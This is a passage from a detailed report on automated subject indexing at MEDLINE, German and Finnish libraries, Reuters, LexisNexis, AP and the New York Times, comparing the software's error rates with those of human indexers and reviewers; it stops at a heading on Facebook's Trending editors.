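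This is good evidence that MTIX distinguishes between humans and animals much better than MTIA did. The evidence that it outperforms people is weaker. By late 2024 there were no new human-indexed records to compare it with, so the researchers used the manually indexed group from 2021 and 2022, which had a different mix of journals and topics.

Curators may also have improved the 2024 result by keeping some of MTIX's errors out of the test. They looked at every record for high-impact publication types such as clinical trials. Because reviewed records count as curated, the test may have excluded many trials, including some that MTIX had mislabelled. The finding that no clinical study was wrongly removed applies to MTIX after curators had taken the articles they considered most important, and doesn't show what would happen if they took none.

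### Errors that stayed in the database

Better software improved the records it indexed but not the older ones. At the 2023 rate, MTIA would have indexed about 2.5 million records in the two years it handled every journal, not counting those from journals automated earlier. Curators have corrected some of them, but Askin and colleagues found that others still had the wrong labels years after publication, and the Cochrane filter continued to remove them.

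The library has considered using MTIX to relabel old records, but only on a limited scale. Relabelling would make earlier searches harder to reproduce. Hundreds of systematic reviews and similar projects used the Cochrane search while MTIA was indexing records, and nobody knows how many relevant trials they missed.

The problems also affected labels for age and sex. Askin and colleagues describe a conference presentation that found a sharp drop in the use of *Female*, *Male*, *Adult* and newborn labels while MTIA was in service. Another study they cite found about 100 records that should have had the heading for intersex people, but MTIA had assigned it to none of them. Searchers who limit their results by age or sex will miss articles that lack the relevant labels.

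Metaphors and names caused the opposite problem, leading the algorithm to add labels that did not belong. In June 2024, Wilson checked all 1,705 automated records with the label *Malus*, the genus of apple trees. The label was wrong in 135 of them, or 7.9%. Of those, 80 used "apple" in a figure of speech, such as "bad apples" or "comparing apples to apples". Another 50 involved names, including the company Apple and a technique for filming cataract surgery, and one mentioned Isaac Newton.

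The error rate was highest for articles published from 2015 to 2019, at 35 of 63 records (56%). In those years the library used automated indexing mainly for comments on other articles and for some of its backlog. Comments tend to have short, playful titles and no abstract, which may be why so many were indexed incorrectly. For articles published between 2022 and 2024, the error rate was about 5%.

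All 82 records that MTIX had indexed were correct. At a 5% error rate, a group of that size would contain about four mistakes, so MTIX seems better at this, although a true error rate of 2% or 3% could easily have gone unnoticed. Earlier software made the 135 errors that Giustini and colleagues attribute to MTIX in their 2026 review. The review also concludes that MTIX does not yet fully match human indexing, which may be true, but the apple errors are not evidence for it.

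A record can also have wrong labels and lack the right ones. Wilson cites the *Nature Cancer* editorial "Tackling Metastasis", which in May 2025 still had the labels *Football* and *Athletic Performance* and none for cancer. Deleting the two wrong labels would spare sports researchers an irrelevant result, but cancer researchers would still not find the editorial by label.

In the preprint *Study Design Indexing in Transition*, Das, Schneider and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error in study-design labels by comparing the library's labels with predictions from their own language model. They used articles from 2016, when people assigned the labels, and from 2025, when software did. They examined only articles where the library's label differed from one of the model's most confident predictions, and had two people judge each article against written definitions.

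When the model disagreed with the library's labels, it was usually right about case reports, case-control studies and cross-sectional studies. For each design, the researchers checked the 100 articles that the model rated most likely to have the design among those the library had not labeled with it. Between 86% and 100% of them had the design. The researchers also checked the 100 articles that the model rated least likely among those the library had labeled with the design, and at most 21% had it. For cohort studies, both the model and the library made many mistakes.

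The researchers picked the cases where a mistake was most likely, so these percentages are not error rates for MEDLINE as a whole. Some of the disagreements come from the library's policy of labeling articles that discuss a study design as well as those that use it. The preprint's abstract gives no separate figures for the two years, so it does not show whether automation made these labels better or worse. If the human labels for cohort studies were unreliable, MTIX, a network trained on them, will have learned some of the mistakes, and comparing its output with similar labels will not expose them.

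In June 2026, Amar-Zifkin and Landry had no results to report from their repeat of the main-concepts study. Until they report some, the independent evidence that quality recovered comes mostly from one kind of label, and the evidence for the other kinds comes from the library's own tests.

### How much of the fall came from losing reviewers

When the library automated a typical journal, it replaced the indexer with an algorithm, stopped using the full text, and left most of the results unreviewed. No study has changed one of these while holding the others constant. But the library's figures allow a rough estimate of what continued review would have achieved.

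MTIA assigned seven or eight labels to an average article. By the curators' standard, 94% of the labels were right and recall was 86%. If each record had eight labels, a curator would therefore delete about one wrong label in every two records and find about 1.2 labels missing from each. An indexer who had read the article and chosen 12 labels would find about six of them missing. Routine review would have closed about a fifth of that gap if the curator had added every label that the abstract supported.

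On these figures, most of the lost recall came from replacing people who read the whole article. A reviewer who read only the abstract would not have restored it. A reviser like those the library used before 2019, who worked from the full text and had to add missed labels, could have restored much more, but the cost per article would have been much closer to that of indexing by hand.

Review seems to have helped more with conspicuous errors. Comparing curated with automated records suggests that curators caught perhaps half of the human studies mislabelled as animal research, and a larger share of the clinical trials. Both estimates depend on how the library selected records for curation, but they fit the causes that Askin and colleagues found. A person can see at once that a diet trial in human volunteers is not an animal study, but has to think about what is absent to notice that a record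 lacks a label for patient education.

The estimate leaves out one indirect effect. If the developers favoured precision because nobody would be deleting bad labels, then removing reviewers caused some of MTIA's missing labels, even though no reviewer would have added them. With curators still checking every record, the developers could have set a looser cut-off and let the curators delete the excess. Judging by the 2014 scores, this might have raised recall by about seven points.

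MTIX reduced the rate of at least one important error from 4.2% to 1.1%. The earlier curators appear to have reduced it by less, since the rate was 2.3% in the records curated under MTIA. This doesn't mean that the reviewers had been unnecessary. MTIX's performance depended on labels that people had made from the full text, curators still corrected some of its output, and feedback from librarians still led to repairs. For instance, the phrase "red flags" no longer gives an article the label *Emblems and Insignia*, according to *Characterizing curation* (2026), a talk on tracking changes to MEDLINE records.

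To find out what reviewers add to MTIX, the library would need indexers to judge MTIX's labels before and after curation. Its curators were already checking a random sample in 2022, so the main expense would be paying people to read the articles in full.

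## National and research libraries in Germany and Finland

Libraries in Germany and Finland divided the work between people and software differently from the National Library of Medicine, whose curators kept checking part of the output after it automated MEDLINE. The German National Library stopped indexing online publications by hand in 2010 and now checks only samples of its software's labels. The ZBW, a German research library for economics, uses software mainly for publications that its staff would not have indexed. In Finnish libraries, a student or librarian accepts or rejects the software's labels.

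| Material | What happened to the people | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| German National Library, online publications | Stopped indexing in 2010; some now check samples | No |
| German National Library, printed theses and books from outside the book trade | Stopped assigning detailed classification numbers in 2017; had not assigned topic labels | No |
| ZBW, most English-language publications | Never present | Not possible |
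| ZBW, core economics literature | Still choose the labels, with suggestions at hand | No, but the same publications have machine and human labels |
| Finnish university theses | Accept or reject each suggestion | No, but a blind test compared software with people |

### How the German National Library withdrew its indexers

The German National Library has had to collect online publications as well as printed ones since 2006. In 2010 it ended human indexing of the online ones, before it had software in service to take over, according to Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues (2025) in *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library*. Software began sorting online publications into about a hundred broad subject categories in 2012 and assigning topic labels in 2014. The labels come from the Integrated Authority File (GND), a controlled vocabulary that German-speaking libraries share.

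The German National Library turned to machine indexing mainly because of the volume of publications. In *Quo vadis Inhaltserschließung der Deutschen Nationalbibliothek?*, Junger (2015) argued that their growing number and variety required other methods alongside human indexing. In 2016 the library added 1.3 million digital works, including about 675,000 journal articles (Mödden, Schöning-Walter and Uhlmann, 2018, *Maschinelle Inhaltserschließung in der Deutschen Nationalbibliothek*), which was more than any realistic number of indexers could have labelled.

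The software didn't cover everything that people had stopped indexing. About 35% of online books got no machine-assigned category because they were fiction or in a language other than German or English. The library used whatever subject information came with these books.

In 2017 the library extended machine indexing to two printed series: university theses, and books published outside the regular book trade, such as company histories and local guides. The library stopped having people assign these books full numbers from the Dewey Decimal Classification, which divides knowledge into numbered classes. Software began adding topic labels, which the two series had not had before. The software worked from scanned tables of contents, which often contain little information, so a person still checked every broad subject category. Nobody routinely checked the new labels. Human indexers continued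 to index books from the regular trade.

The 2017 change therefore removed reliable Dewey numbers assigned by people and added less reliable labels assigned by machine. Testing the labels alone cannot show whether this left searchers better off.

### Quality under the first software

The company Averbis supplied the library's first software, which assigned categories with a model trained on human-classified publications and labels by matching words. *Maschinelle Indexierung am Beispiel der DNB* (Wiesenmüller, 2018) describes the matching process. The software cut each phrase into stems, so the German for "inflammatory diseases of the heart muscle" became four fragments meaning roughly "inflame", "ill", "heart" and "muscle". It then compared these with the fragments of every label in the vocabulary, tried to identify the intended meaning of ambiguous words, ranked the matches and kept up to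 seven.

The machine-assigned categories were fairly good. Over five years, the library compared about 18% of those for online publications with ones assigned by people, and 76% agreed. Agreement was 92% in law and 87% in medicine, but poor in small subjects such as South American history, where the model had few examples to learn from.

Labels were harder. Librarians rated them on a four-point scale, which Mödden and Karg (2018), in *Maschinelle Indexierung der Deutschen Nationalbibliothek*, define:

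- *Very useful*: the label fully and accurately describes an essential aspect of the text.
- *Useful*: it accurately describes an important aspect, but somewhat too broadly or narrowly.
- *Slightly useful*: it describes an important aspect inadequately, without being completely wrong.
- *Wrong*: it describes no important aspect, and is incorrect or no help.

In one example, a thesis analysed the wake behind a manoeuvring ship. The German word for wake is *Nachstrom*, so the label *Nachstrom* that the software assigned looks right, but in the vocabulary it refers to electric current. Librarians rated this and another of the software's five labels wrong, and added three that were missing, including one for ship propellers.

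The share of wrong labels was 22% for online publications from 2016 and 18% for printed theses indexed between April and November 2017. Librarians rated whole records much less favorably, judging 5% of the theses' records very good, 33% good, 40% mediocre and 22% unusable.

As with MEDLINE's main concepts, one fault can spoil a whole record. If each of five labels has an independent 18% chance of being wrong, only 37% of records have no wrong label. A record can also have five acceptable labels and still lack one for its main subject.

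### Wiesenmüller's analysis and the library's answers

Heidrun Wiesenmüller, who teaches at a university in Stuttgart, examined records mainly from the series of books published outside the book trade. She looked for typical problems rather than drawing a random sample, so her examples show how the software failed but not how often.

Many errors arose because words in a table of contents don't always name a topic. The volume from a conference on German-Polish places of remembrance, held in a hotel in Allenstein, received the labels *Congress*, *Allenstein* and *Hotel*. A medical thesis on shoulder replacements received *Result* and *Discussion* from its chapter headings. A history of a haulage company received no label for the company, but was labelled *Spree* and *Brandenburg* because local politicians had written greetings for it.

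Cutting words into stems caused other errors. A publication on sewage works received the label *Idleness*, apparently because the software reduced *Faulung*, the digestion of sludge, to *faul*, which also means "lazy". The software handled names particularly badly. A book about 1968 had an entry headed "King, Martin Luther (1929–1968)", and the software assigned the book the label for the sixteenth-century reformer Martin Luther.

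Ranking the matches didn't help much, since most words in a table of contents occur only once or twice. A hiking club's 51-page anniversary booklet received the label *Nordic Walking*, although the activity took up only about one page. The method worked when the table of contents repeated the topic, as in a thesis on acupuncture for depression during pregnancy, which received exactly those three labels.

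Wiesenmüller concluded that the software fell far short of the 80% quality that people often assume for machine indexing. The library's own figure for theses was higher, with 82% of the labels at least slightly useful. But the theses were probably easier to index than her material, because they tend to have descriptive titles, while company histories and local guides are full of names. Mödden and Karg also counted a label as acceptable if it was merely "not completely wrong". By the stricter standard of useful or very useful, the figure for theses was 60%.

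The library did not dispute that these kinds of error occurred. At the 2018 conference where Wiesenmüller spoke, Mödden and Karg reported that the software misinterpreted metaphors and promotional titles, mistook contributors' names for topics, and confused banks with benches, which are the same word in German. They proposed improving the vocabulary and giving the software abstracts and cover texts as well as tables of contents. The library also marked machine-assigned labels in its catalogue and preferred human labels when a record had both.

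The main disagreement was over what to compare machine labels with. The German National Library compared them with no labels, which is what these two series had before. Wiesenmüller pointed out that regional libraries often index the same books, so the national library could copy their labels. It even failed to reuse its own labels. When a museum and a commercial publisher issued the same exhibition catalogue, people labelled the commercial edition and software labelled the museum's. She wanted the library to use the software only where human indexing was completely unrealistic. If she was right about how many books other libraries had labelled, machine indexing made some records worse than they needed to be.

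A reviewer could have deleted *Idleness* and *Hotel* within seconds. Missing names were harder to fix because the vocabulary has no label for some of them.

### From text to label in the replacement system

Averbis announced in 2018 that it would stop developing the software, according to Mödden (2022), in *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and bibliographic control*. The German National Library built a replacement around Annif, an open-source toolkit from the National Library of Finland that lets a library combine several indexing methods. The new system went into service in spring 2022. It handles a German-language online publication as follows:

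1. Each day, the system collects a list of new publications to index.
2. It extracts the text from the PDF or e-book file and fetches the title from the catalogue.
3. A language detector decides whether to use the German or the English models.
4. One model assigns a broad subject category. In 54 of the categories, another model then adds a shortened Dewey number.
5. Four more models suggest topic labels, each with a confidence score.
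6. Annif merges the four lists into one.
7. The system keeps the labels with the highest scores and writes them to the catalogue.

In the library's published test, step 7 kept at most seven labels, each with a score of at least 0.04 out of 1. Labels that pass these two limits are added to the record and published without anyone approving them. Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. Each Dewey model covers only one category, so a publication assigned to the wrong category also gets a wrong Dewey number.

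Three of the four models in step 5 learn from publications that people have labelled. *Annif and Finto AI* (Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, 2022) gives the example of a model that suggests *renewable energy sources* for a text about smart grids and batteries, because those words were common in texts with that label. Such a model can't suggest a label missing from its training data, and 84% of the 1.4 million labels available for indexing have never appeared on a record in the library's collection. The fourth model therefore compares words in the text with the vocabulary, much as Averbis did, and can suggest any label.

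Uhlmann (2020), in *Automatische Vergabe von GND-Schlagwörtern mit Annif*, showed that a learning model and a word-matching model complement each other. In a test on 2,783 tables of contents, indexers had used 4,844 different labels. The learning model found 3,067 of these at least once and the word-matching model found 1,770, but both found only 647 of the same labels. Together they found 86% of the labels, compared with 63% for the learning model alone.

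The library also found that a model works best on the type of text it trained on. One of the three learning models trained on 218,000 full texts, another on 1.4 million titles and the third on 720,000 tables of contents. For a new publication, the system puts the title in front of the first 50,000 characters of text. It gives the combined text to the full-text model and the word-matching model, the first 10,000 characters to the model for tables of contents, and the first 150 to the model for titles.

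### Results by document type and subject

Before choosing Annif, the library had its indexers rate labels from both systems on the same four-point scale:

| Sample | Software | Useful or very useful | Slightly useful | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed theses, 2017 | Averbis | 60% | 23% | 18% |
| 434 online publications, 2020 | Averbis | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| 434 online publications, 2020 | Annif | 69% | 22% | 9% |
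| 702 online publications, later test | Annif | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The two 2020 samples contained different publications, so the comparison is approximate, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to 9%. Averbis's 22% matches the library's figure for 2016. The old software's performance apparently changed little in four years without routine review, although two samples could easily miss a small change.

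Missing labels were a bigger problem than wrong ones. In the 2020 test, Annif assigned about one wrong label for every three publications, while indexers thought each publication lacked 1.7 labels on average, down from 2.0 with Averbis. As in MEDLINE, a reviewer who only deleted labels would have left most of the faults in place.

Measured against earlier human labels, Annif's best method had an F1 of 41% on tables of contents and 34% on full texts, while Averbis scored about 27% on both. The difference between Annif's two scores may come from training, because the library had five times as many labelled tables of contents as full texts. The combined system that Poley and colleagues tested on 10,682 full texts reached an F1 of 47%, with a precision of 46% and a recall of 61%.

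As with MEDLINE's neural network, many of the labels the original indexer had not chosen were probably acceptable. When experts judged similar labels directly, they rejected only about 10%.

The library also checked how the new category model performed in daily use. Between August 2023 and March 2024, the model categorised 58,828 German-language online publications, and 6,571 of them had a printed edition that a person had categorised. The model's category matched the person's in 80% of these cases. F1 was 95% in law and 85% in medicine. It was below 70% in 51 of the categories, but these contained only 17% of the publications.

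At that rate, a person would have chosen a different category for about 37,000 of the 188,000 German-language online publications that the system categorised in 2023. The true number could be higher, because books with a printed edition probably have clearer texts than online-only publications.

This check is possible only because people still categorise printed books. In their normal work, the indexers of the regular book trade also produce new training labels, and the library retrains its models several times a year. Experts who check samples also add missing labels, which go into the training data. In *Automated Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Mergel, Kühler and colleagues, 2026), one employee says that librarians do not look at all the results but that quality control has never become unnecessary. The library thus stopped correcting individual online records but kept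 people for training, practice and fault detection.

None of this measures what the library lost in 2010. That would take a blind comparison of online publications that people indexed before then with similar ones that software indexed later. The library's ratings don't include a human-indexed group, so they show how much the software improved but not how close it came to the indexers it replaced.

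### Language models against specialised classifiers

The library has also tested whether large language models could do better than its current methods. *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing Methods on German Scientific Literature* (Kähler, 2025) compared five methods on scientific texts from twenty subject groups. Two were already in use in Annif, and two were improved versions of these that use neural networks to represent the meaning of a text. The fifth used several language models, which were given a few labelled examples and generated keywords for a new document. Another program then matched those keywords to the vocabulary.

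For a test document titled "Scientific Integrity in Qualitative Social Sciences and Public Health Research", the library's usual learning method scored *Healthcare System* and *Medicine* highest. These labels are common but don't capture the document's main subject. The language models scored *Research Ethics* and *Qualitative Social Science* highest.

Kähler measured quality against earlier human labels for 8,415 documents and through expert ratings of about 1,100 documents per method. The ratings gave partial credit. If a method assigns ten labels and the original indexer chose four of them, ordinary precision is 40%. If experts rate the other six as worth 2.5 correct labels in total, graded precision is (4 + 2.5)/10, or 65%. Graded precision therefore favours methods that assign sensible labels the indexer did not use.

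The neural versions outperformed the methods they were based on. Kähler concluded from the expert ratings that language models had great potential, particularly for rare labels and ambiguous words, but cost much more to run. The experts rated each method on its own set of documents, so small differences in the ratings could come from the documents rather than the methods.

A larger test gave a less favourable result. In *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset*, D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2026) compared systems on about 26,000 catalogue records from TIB, a German library for science and technology. For each record, the systems produced a ranked list of labels from only the title and abstract.

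The measure, called nDCG, gives more credit for correct labels near the top of the list. A correct label counts 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. If a record has two correct labels and a system puts them first and third, the system scores 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. On the first five labels, the German National Library's language-model system scored 0.49, and a system built on Annif scored 0.60.

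The better system also used language models to translate the records, write additional training examples and reorder the final list, while trained classifiers chose the candidate labels. The result therefore favours combining the two over prompting a language model alone. The prompted system used small models of about 8 billion parameters that had not been trained for the task, so its performance is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

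TIB's subject librarians then checked a small number of records and again preferred the Annif-based system. The language-model system made most of its errors when matching keywords to the vocabulary, and many of its labels were correct but too broad. Neither benchmark included new human labels for the same documents, so the benchmarks can help a library choose software but not decide whether that software needs a reviewer.

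### The ZBW publishes machine labels until a person replaces them

The ZBW's indexing service, AutoSE, also uses Annif but works from much less text. Kasprzik (2023) reports in *Automating Subject Indexing at ZBW* that AutoSE checks for new English-language publications every hour and assigns labels from a controlled vocabulary for economics, using only the title and any keywords the author supplied. F1 averages 55% with the keywords and 47% without them.

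Before publishing labels, AutoSE removes those with low confidence and those on a list of known errors. Until 2022, it also rejected the whole set for a publication unless at least two labels came from core areas of economics. The ZBW has since replaced this rule with a model that estimates the quality of each record. Filtering makes the published labels look better than the raw output, but it leaves some publications without labels.

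Most of the material that the ZBW labels by machine had no human reviewers to remove. The service labelled more than 100,000 publications in the first six months after it went live in July 2021, while the library's indexers label about 30,000 a year. By December 2022, 1.3 million records, about a quarter of the ZBW's holdings, had machine labels. Without the service, most of these would probably have had no labels from the economics vocabulary.

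The ZBW kept human indexers for its core literature. They see the machine's suggestions, marked as such, and can add one with a click. When they finish, the library hides the machine labels and shows the indexers' labels instead. Until then, the publication may carry unreviewed machine labels, so searchers get a rough description early and a better one later. This avoids much of the conflict between speed and accuracy that MEDLINE faced, but only for the literature that indexers eventually reach.

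The ZBW compares the two sets of labels each time to monitor its software. This comparison comes close to saving labels before and after review, but it probably overstates the software's quality because the indexers have seen its suggestions. It also covers only the core literature, which may be easier or harder to label than the rest.

About once a year, ZBW experts also rate the labels on a sample of around 1,000 publications. They rate each label on a four-level quality scale, then rate the set as a whole, and they can list missing labels. The experts found through these reviews, for example, that the software used the labels for "theory" and "USA" too often.

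Kasprzik (2022), in *AutoSE*, gives the review results for 2019 and 2020, before and after the ZBW changed its methods. The largest group of label ratings grew from 51.7% to 67.1%. This was presumably the top level, since Kasprzik presents the reviews as confirming that the new methods were better, but neither work names the four levels. Two other groups shrank, from 17.4% to 11.8% and from 18.6% to 8.8%. The remaining group was 12.3% in both years. If that group was the wrong labels, the new methods improved mediocre labels without reducing outright errors.

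Ratings of whole publications changed much less. The most common rating fell from 47.6% to 44.4% of publications, and another rose from 32.2% to 36.4%. With samples of 1,000, chance could produce shifts almost this large. Better individual labels apparently did little to improve whole records, perhaps because the same concepts were still missing.

### Finland keeps a person in charge of each label

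The National Library of Finland launched Finto AI, a public indexing service built on Annif, in May 2020. A library's system sends it a document's text and receives a list of suggested labels. A person then chooses which to keep and can add others.

The person who reviews the suggestions depends on the library. At the University of Jyväskylä, which began using an Annif prototype in 2017, students accept or reject each suggestion when they upload their theses, and library staff later check and correct the result. At the national library, only a cataloguer sees the suggestions for electronic publications that individuals deposit. A Finnish book distributor uses the suggestions to prepare records for non-fiction books, and staff correct the labels before libraries and shops receive the records.

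Jyväskylä saves the original suggestions, the students' choices and the final labels. Suominen and colleagues measured how similar these were to one another under several versions of the software. The suggestions became much closer to both the students' choices and the final labels when the first full version replaced the prototype, and slightly closer after later updates.

They report this as F1, which differs from an acceptance rate. If a student accepts four of five suggestions and adds three labels, the acceptance rate is 80% but F1 is 67%. The increase may also have come from better suggestions or from students becoming more willing to accept them. Students are rarely experts in indexing, and accepting a ready-made list is easier than correcting it.

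Experts could judge the students' labels and the final labels in Jyväskylä's records without knowing which are which. This could show what the final check by library staff adds. If it adds little, the university could have staff check only a sample.

A blind test in 2019 gives some idea of what people add to the software. Suominen and colleagues asked 48 participants, mostly librarians and information specialists, to rate labels for 50 documents on a scale from 1 to 5. Each document had more than ten sets of labels from different people and programs, and the participants did not know the source of each set. The best version of the software usually scored about 3, while people working without it scored between 3.5 and 4, with professionals scoring highest.

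Indexers without professional training who used the software's suggestions scored higher than the software alone, but by less than one point, so removing them would have lowered quality only slightly. They scored lower than people who had no suggestions. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one would have judged differently without it.

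## News agencies and news platforms

Reuters first replaced indexers with software around 1990, about thirty years before the National Library of Medicine automated MEDLINE. It had people check every result for a later, larger product, and its counts from 1997 show how many stories they changed. Facebook dismissed people who selected news stories in 2016, as did Microsoft in 2020, and a widely reported mistake followed each time. Neither company published error rates from before and after the dismissals.

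### How CONSTRUE labelled a story

Carnegie Group, a US software company, built a system for Reuters called CONSTRUE, which used hand-written rules. *A News Story Categorization System*, by Hayes, Knecht and Cellio, describes an early pilot that assigned six of 72 topics, including war, shipping and metals.

The pilot software first searched a story for words linked to a concept such as conflict, giving two points to a strong clue and one to a weak clue. If the conflict words earned at least four points, the software proposed both *War* and *Disorders*, the topic for riots and unrest. It then looked for signs that the words were misleading. A report of a "pitched battle" at Wimbledon earned enough points for both topics, but the word "tennis" ruled them out.

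The developers tested the pilot on 500 new stories that people had already labelled. Averaged over the six topics, recall was 84% and precision 72%. A colleague who had not worked on the software then judged each disagreement, without knowing whether the software or the person had chosen the topic. After these judgements, recall and precision were both 93%. The judging was blind, unlike the National Library of Medicine's later adjudication of 185 articles, but it was generous to the software, because every debatable topic counted as correct.

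By the same standard, the people had a recall of 94% and a precision of 100%. They left out topics about as often as the software did, but almost never added a wrong one. The software clearly mislabelled 28 of the 500 stories, sometimes in ways that Hayes and colleagues thought no person would. For example, it labelled a report on the Pope's visit to Colombia as a metals story because the background section mentioned emerald mines. The software covered only six topics, so a version covering all 72 would probably have mislabelled more stories.

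Reuters first used CONSTRUE to replace the people who indexed Country Reports, an online service that arranged news by country and type. The developers reported that it was about as accurate overall as the indexers, more consistent and much faster, and that the savings alone justified it. Wasson, in *Large-scale Controlled Vocabulary Indexing for Named Entities*, cites 94% recall and 84% precision for a Reuters system built with Carnegie Group's software, which means about one in six of the labels it assigned was wrong. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* cautions that a similar score for CONSTRUE came from a subset of Reuters stories that may have been unusually easy.

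### What Reuters' editors changed in 1997

By 1996 a descendant of CONSTRUE was labelling stories for Reuters Business Briefing, a database for business customers. Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *RCV1*, reconstructed the process from documents and interviews, because no formal record of it had survived. Each story needed at least one label for its topic and one for its region, and could also have labels for industries. It went through three stages:

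1. The software assigned labels.
2. If the story lacked a topic or a region, an editor added the missing labels and could change the others.
3. Every six hours, an editor reviewed all the waiting stories, including those that a colleague had just edited, and corrected any remaining mistakes.

This was routine review, and it covered 817,860 stories in 1997. The counts show what Reuters would have published if it had kept the software and removed the editors:

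| What happened to the story | Stories | Share | Without editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software missed a required label, so an editor stepped in | 312,140 | 38% | No topic or no region |
| Software met the minimum, but a reviewer changed the labels | 334,975 | 41% | At least one label that a reviewer would have changed |
| Software met the minimum, and no reviewer changed anything | 170,745 | 21% | The same labels |

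Editors overruled the software on 79% of stories. Without them, no story would have been labelled as an obituary or as human interest, because Reuters thought those topics were too hard for the software and had written no rules for them.

The 79% is the share of stories with at least one changed label, so, as with MEDLINE's main concepts, it is compatible with high scores for individual labels. At the 94% recall and 84% precision that Wasson cites, about 62% of stories that should have four labels would need a change, if the errors are independent. An organisation that is given those two figures may not expect its reviewers to change most stories.

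Some of the recorded corrections probably did not fix real mistakes. Rose, Stevenson and Whitehead, who worked at Reuters, note in *The Reuters Corpus Volume 1* that some editors opened a story only to check it, and the system recorded a correction even if they changed nothing. Editors could also replace one reasonable label with another. When Reuters later compared replacement software, it counted only labels that an expert actively disagreed with, since many others could reasonably be present or absent.

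The true share of stories that needed an editor was therefore probably below 79%, but it was unlikely to be far below 38%, because 38% of stories failed Reuters' own minimum. Even at 38%, the drop in quality would have been large.

Reviewers changed a far smaller share of the stories that a colleague had already edited. Both accounts of the Reuters collection put this share at 13.4%, but their own counts give 23,289 out of 312,140, or 7.5%. Reviewers could see from a mark on each story whether a person had edited it, and they may have checked the edited stories less carefully. If so, the gap between 66% for the software's labels and 7.5% for people's labels exaggerates the difference in quality, though probably not by enough to reverse it.

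Checks on stories that an editor had already handled made up 28% of all the times someone looked at a story, but produced only 6.5% of the changes in the final review. These counts suggest that Reuters could have replaced those checks with an audit sample with little loss of quality. Ending review of the software's own labels would have saved more time but reduced quality far more.

The review was also quick. Rose and colleagues say that about a dozen people reviewed stories full time, in shifts. If each worked 1,760 hours a year, they had just over a minute each time they looked at a story. An editor could notice a missing country in that time but could hardly read a story of several thousand words. A senior editor checked a sample every month and told the editors about errors. Lewis and colleagues could not obtain the results of these checks for publication, so nobody outside Reuters knows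 how many mistakes remained after review.

### Topics, industries and regions

Reuters counted corrected stories rather than corrected labels, so its figures cannot show whether topics, industries or regions needed the most work. Duplicates offer some indirect evidence. Lewis and colleagues found 6,271 pairs of stories with the same headline and text, and compared the labels on the two copies:

| Type of label | Labels available | Pairs with different labels | Differing pairs where one copy had all the other's labels and more |
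|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 103 | 67% | 44% |
| Industries | 354 | 24% | 89% |
| Regions | 366 | 15% | 83% |

Topic labels were the least consistent, although Reuters had the fewest of them to choose from. Industry labels seem more consistent than they were, because more than half of all stories had none and two copies of a story count as agreeing when neither has one. When agreement was measured one label at a time, industry labels had the lowest agreement of the three types.

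Lewis and colleagues suspect that many duplicates exist because the archive kept a story both before and after an editor corrected it. If so, the last column shows that editors mostly added or deleted industry and region labels but often swapped one topic label for another, which depends more on judgement. The pairs would then overstate how much two editors working independently would have disagreed.

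By 2002 Reuters had replaced the rules with software that learned from labelled stories. Under the old system, a specialist had to write rules for each new topic, so it was slow to adapt when the news changed. It also didn't show how confident it was in its classifications, so editors could not concentrate on doubtful stories. The new software produced confidence scores, and only stories with low scores went to an editor. Neither account gives error rates for this selective review.

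### Company names at LexisNexis

Software can do much better on a narrower task. Around 2000, LexisNexis, a news and legal database company, was adding 100,000 news articles a day, far too many for people to label. Its software labeled articles with the names of the companies they were substantially about, without anyone approving the labels.

The software generated most of its rules from the business names. It derived shorter forms such as "Samson Computing" and "Samson" from "Samson Computing Supply Inc.", and gave the more ambiguous forms less weight. It therefore didn't need human labels, which would have been hard to get because half of the 40,000 businesses the company checked had appeared in at most one article in two years.

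Before launch, an analyst reviewed each of more than 13,500 test articles. Recall was 92% and precision 96.5%. After launch, Wasson reports, spot checks covering more than 100,000 articles routinely found both between 90% and 96%. This is some evidence that quality did not drop sharply at launch or decline quickly afterward, although Wasson does not give results by date. Accuracy was about ten points lower when the company tried the software on the parties in court cases instead of on news.

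People had never labelled these articles, so LexisNexis had no reviewers to remove. Its results show only that unreviewed labels can be good when each one has a definite answer and a recognisable name.

### Who approves labels at the Associated Press and the New York Times

The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, also publishes labels without editors' approval. It began automated labelling in 2007. By 2013 its software was labelling about 100,000 articles, photographs and captions a day, according to Poynter (2013), a US journalism institute. Stuart Myles, who led the team, said AP wanted to publish quickly without burdening its editors with approving every label.

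AP instead checked the rules behind the labels. Its staff tested a new rule for up to two weeks before using it, ran daily and weekly reports, and took complaints from customers and editors. Every label had to reach at least 85% precision and recall, and most were above 90%. At AP's volume, 90% precision would still mean 50,000 wrong labels a day if each item had five labels.

In one example, the software tagged a story about Dallas Seavey, a former wrestling champion who had become the youngest winner of the Iditarod, a long-distance sled dog race. It correctly chose *Greco-Roman wrestling* and *Sled dog racing*, but added *Dogs*, which AP reserved for pets, and missed *Record-setting event*.

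A later account casts doubt on the 85% figure. In Harvard University's *Associated Press Capstone Project* (2018), students who worked with AP wrote that AP relied on spot checks and complaints, and had no formal set of correctly labelled articles to measure accuracy against. Poynter had described a "gold set" of articles, on which AP reran its rules after each change to check that the results stayed the same. Both accounts may be right, because such a test detects unintended changes in the labels but not labels that were wrong from the start. Recall is especially hard to measure without a labelled set, as one of AP's managers acknowledged to Poynter, because nobody knows how many relevant articles the software has missed.

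The students' examples resemble MEDLINE's errors. An article about the warship USS Constitution received the label *Constitutions*. The labels on an article about the death of the manager of the pop group Maroon 5 included neither the manager nor the group. The students chose these cases to show what their software could add, so the examples don't indicate how often AP's labels were wrong.

The New York Times uses software to suggest labels, but someone in the newsroom must select each one before it goes onto an article, according to Parrucci, a senior taxonomist at the paper. Editors can also search for labels the software missed and request new ones.

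Every day, the taxonomists also briefly review a selection of that day's articles for missing or unnecessary labels. They correct the rules that caused bad suggestions and send the newsroom staff who approve the suggestions a report with good examples and advice. The taxonomists also write rules to distinguish people with the same name. If an article mentions "composer" or "Nixon in China", the software suggests the composer John Adams instead of the US president. The German National Library's first software had no such protection and confused Martin Luther King with Martin Luther.

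Parrucci gives no correction rate, but the Times could calculate one if it saved the software's suggestions alongside the newsroom's choices, as the University of Jyväskylä does for student theses.

### Facebook's Trending editors

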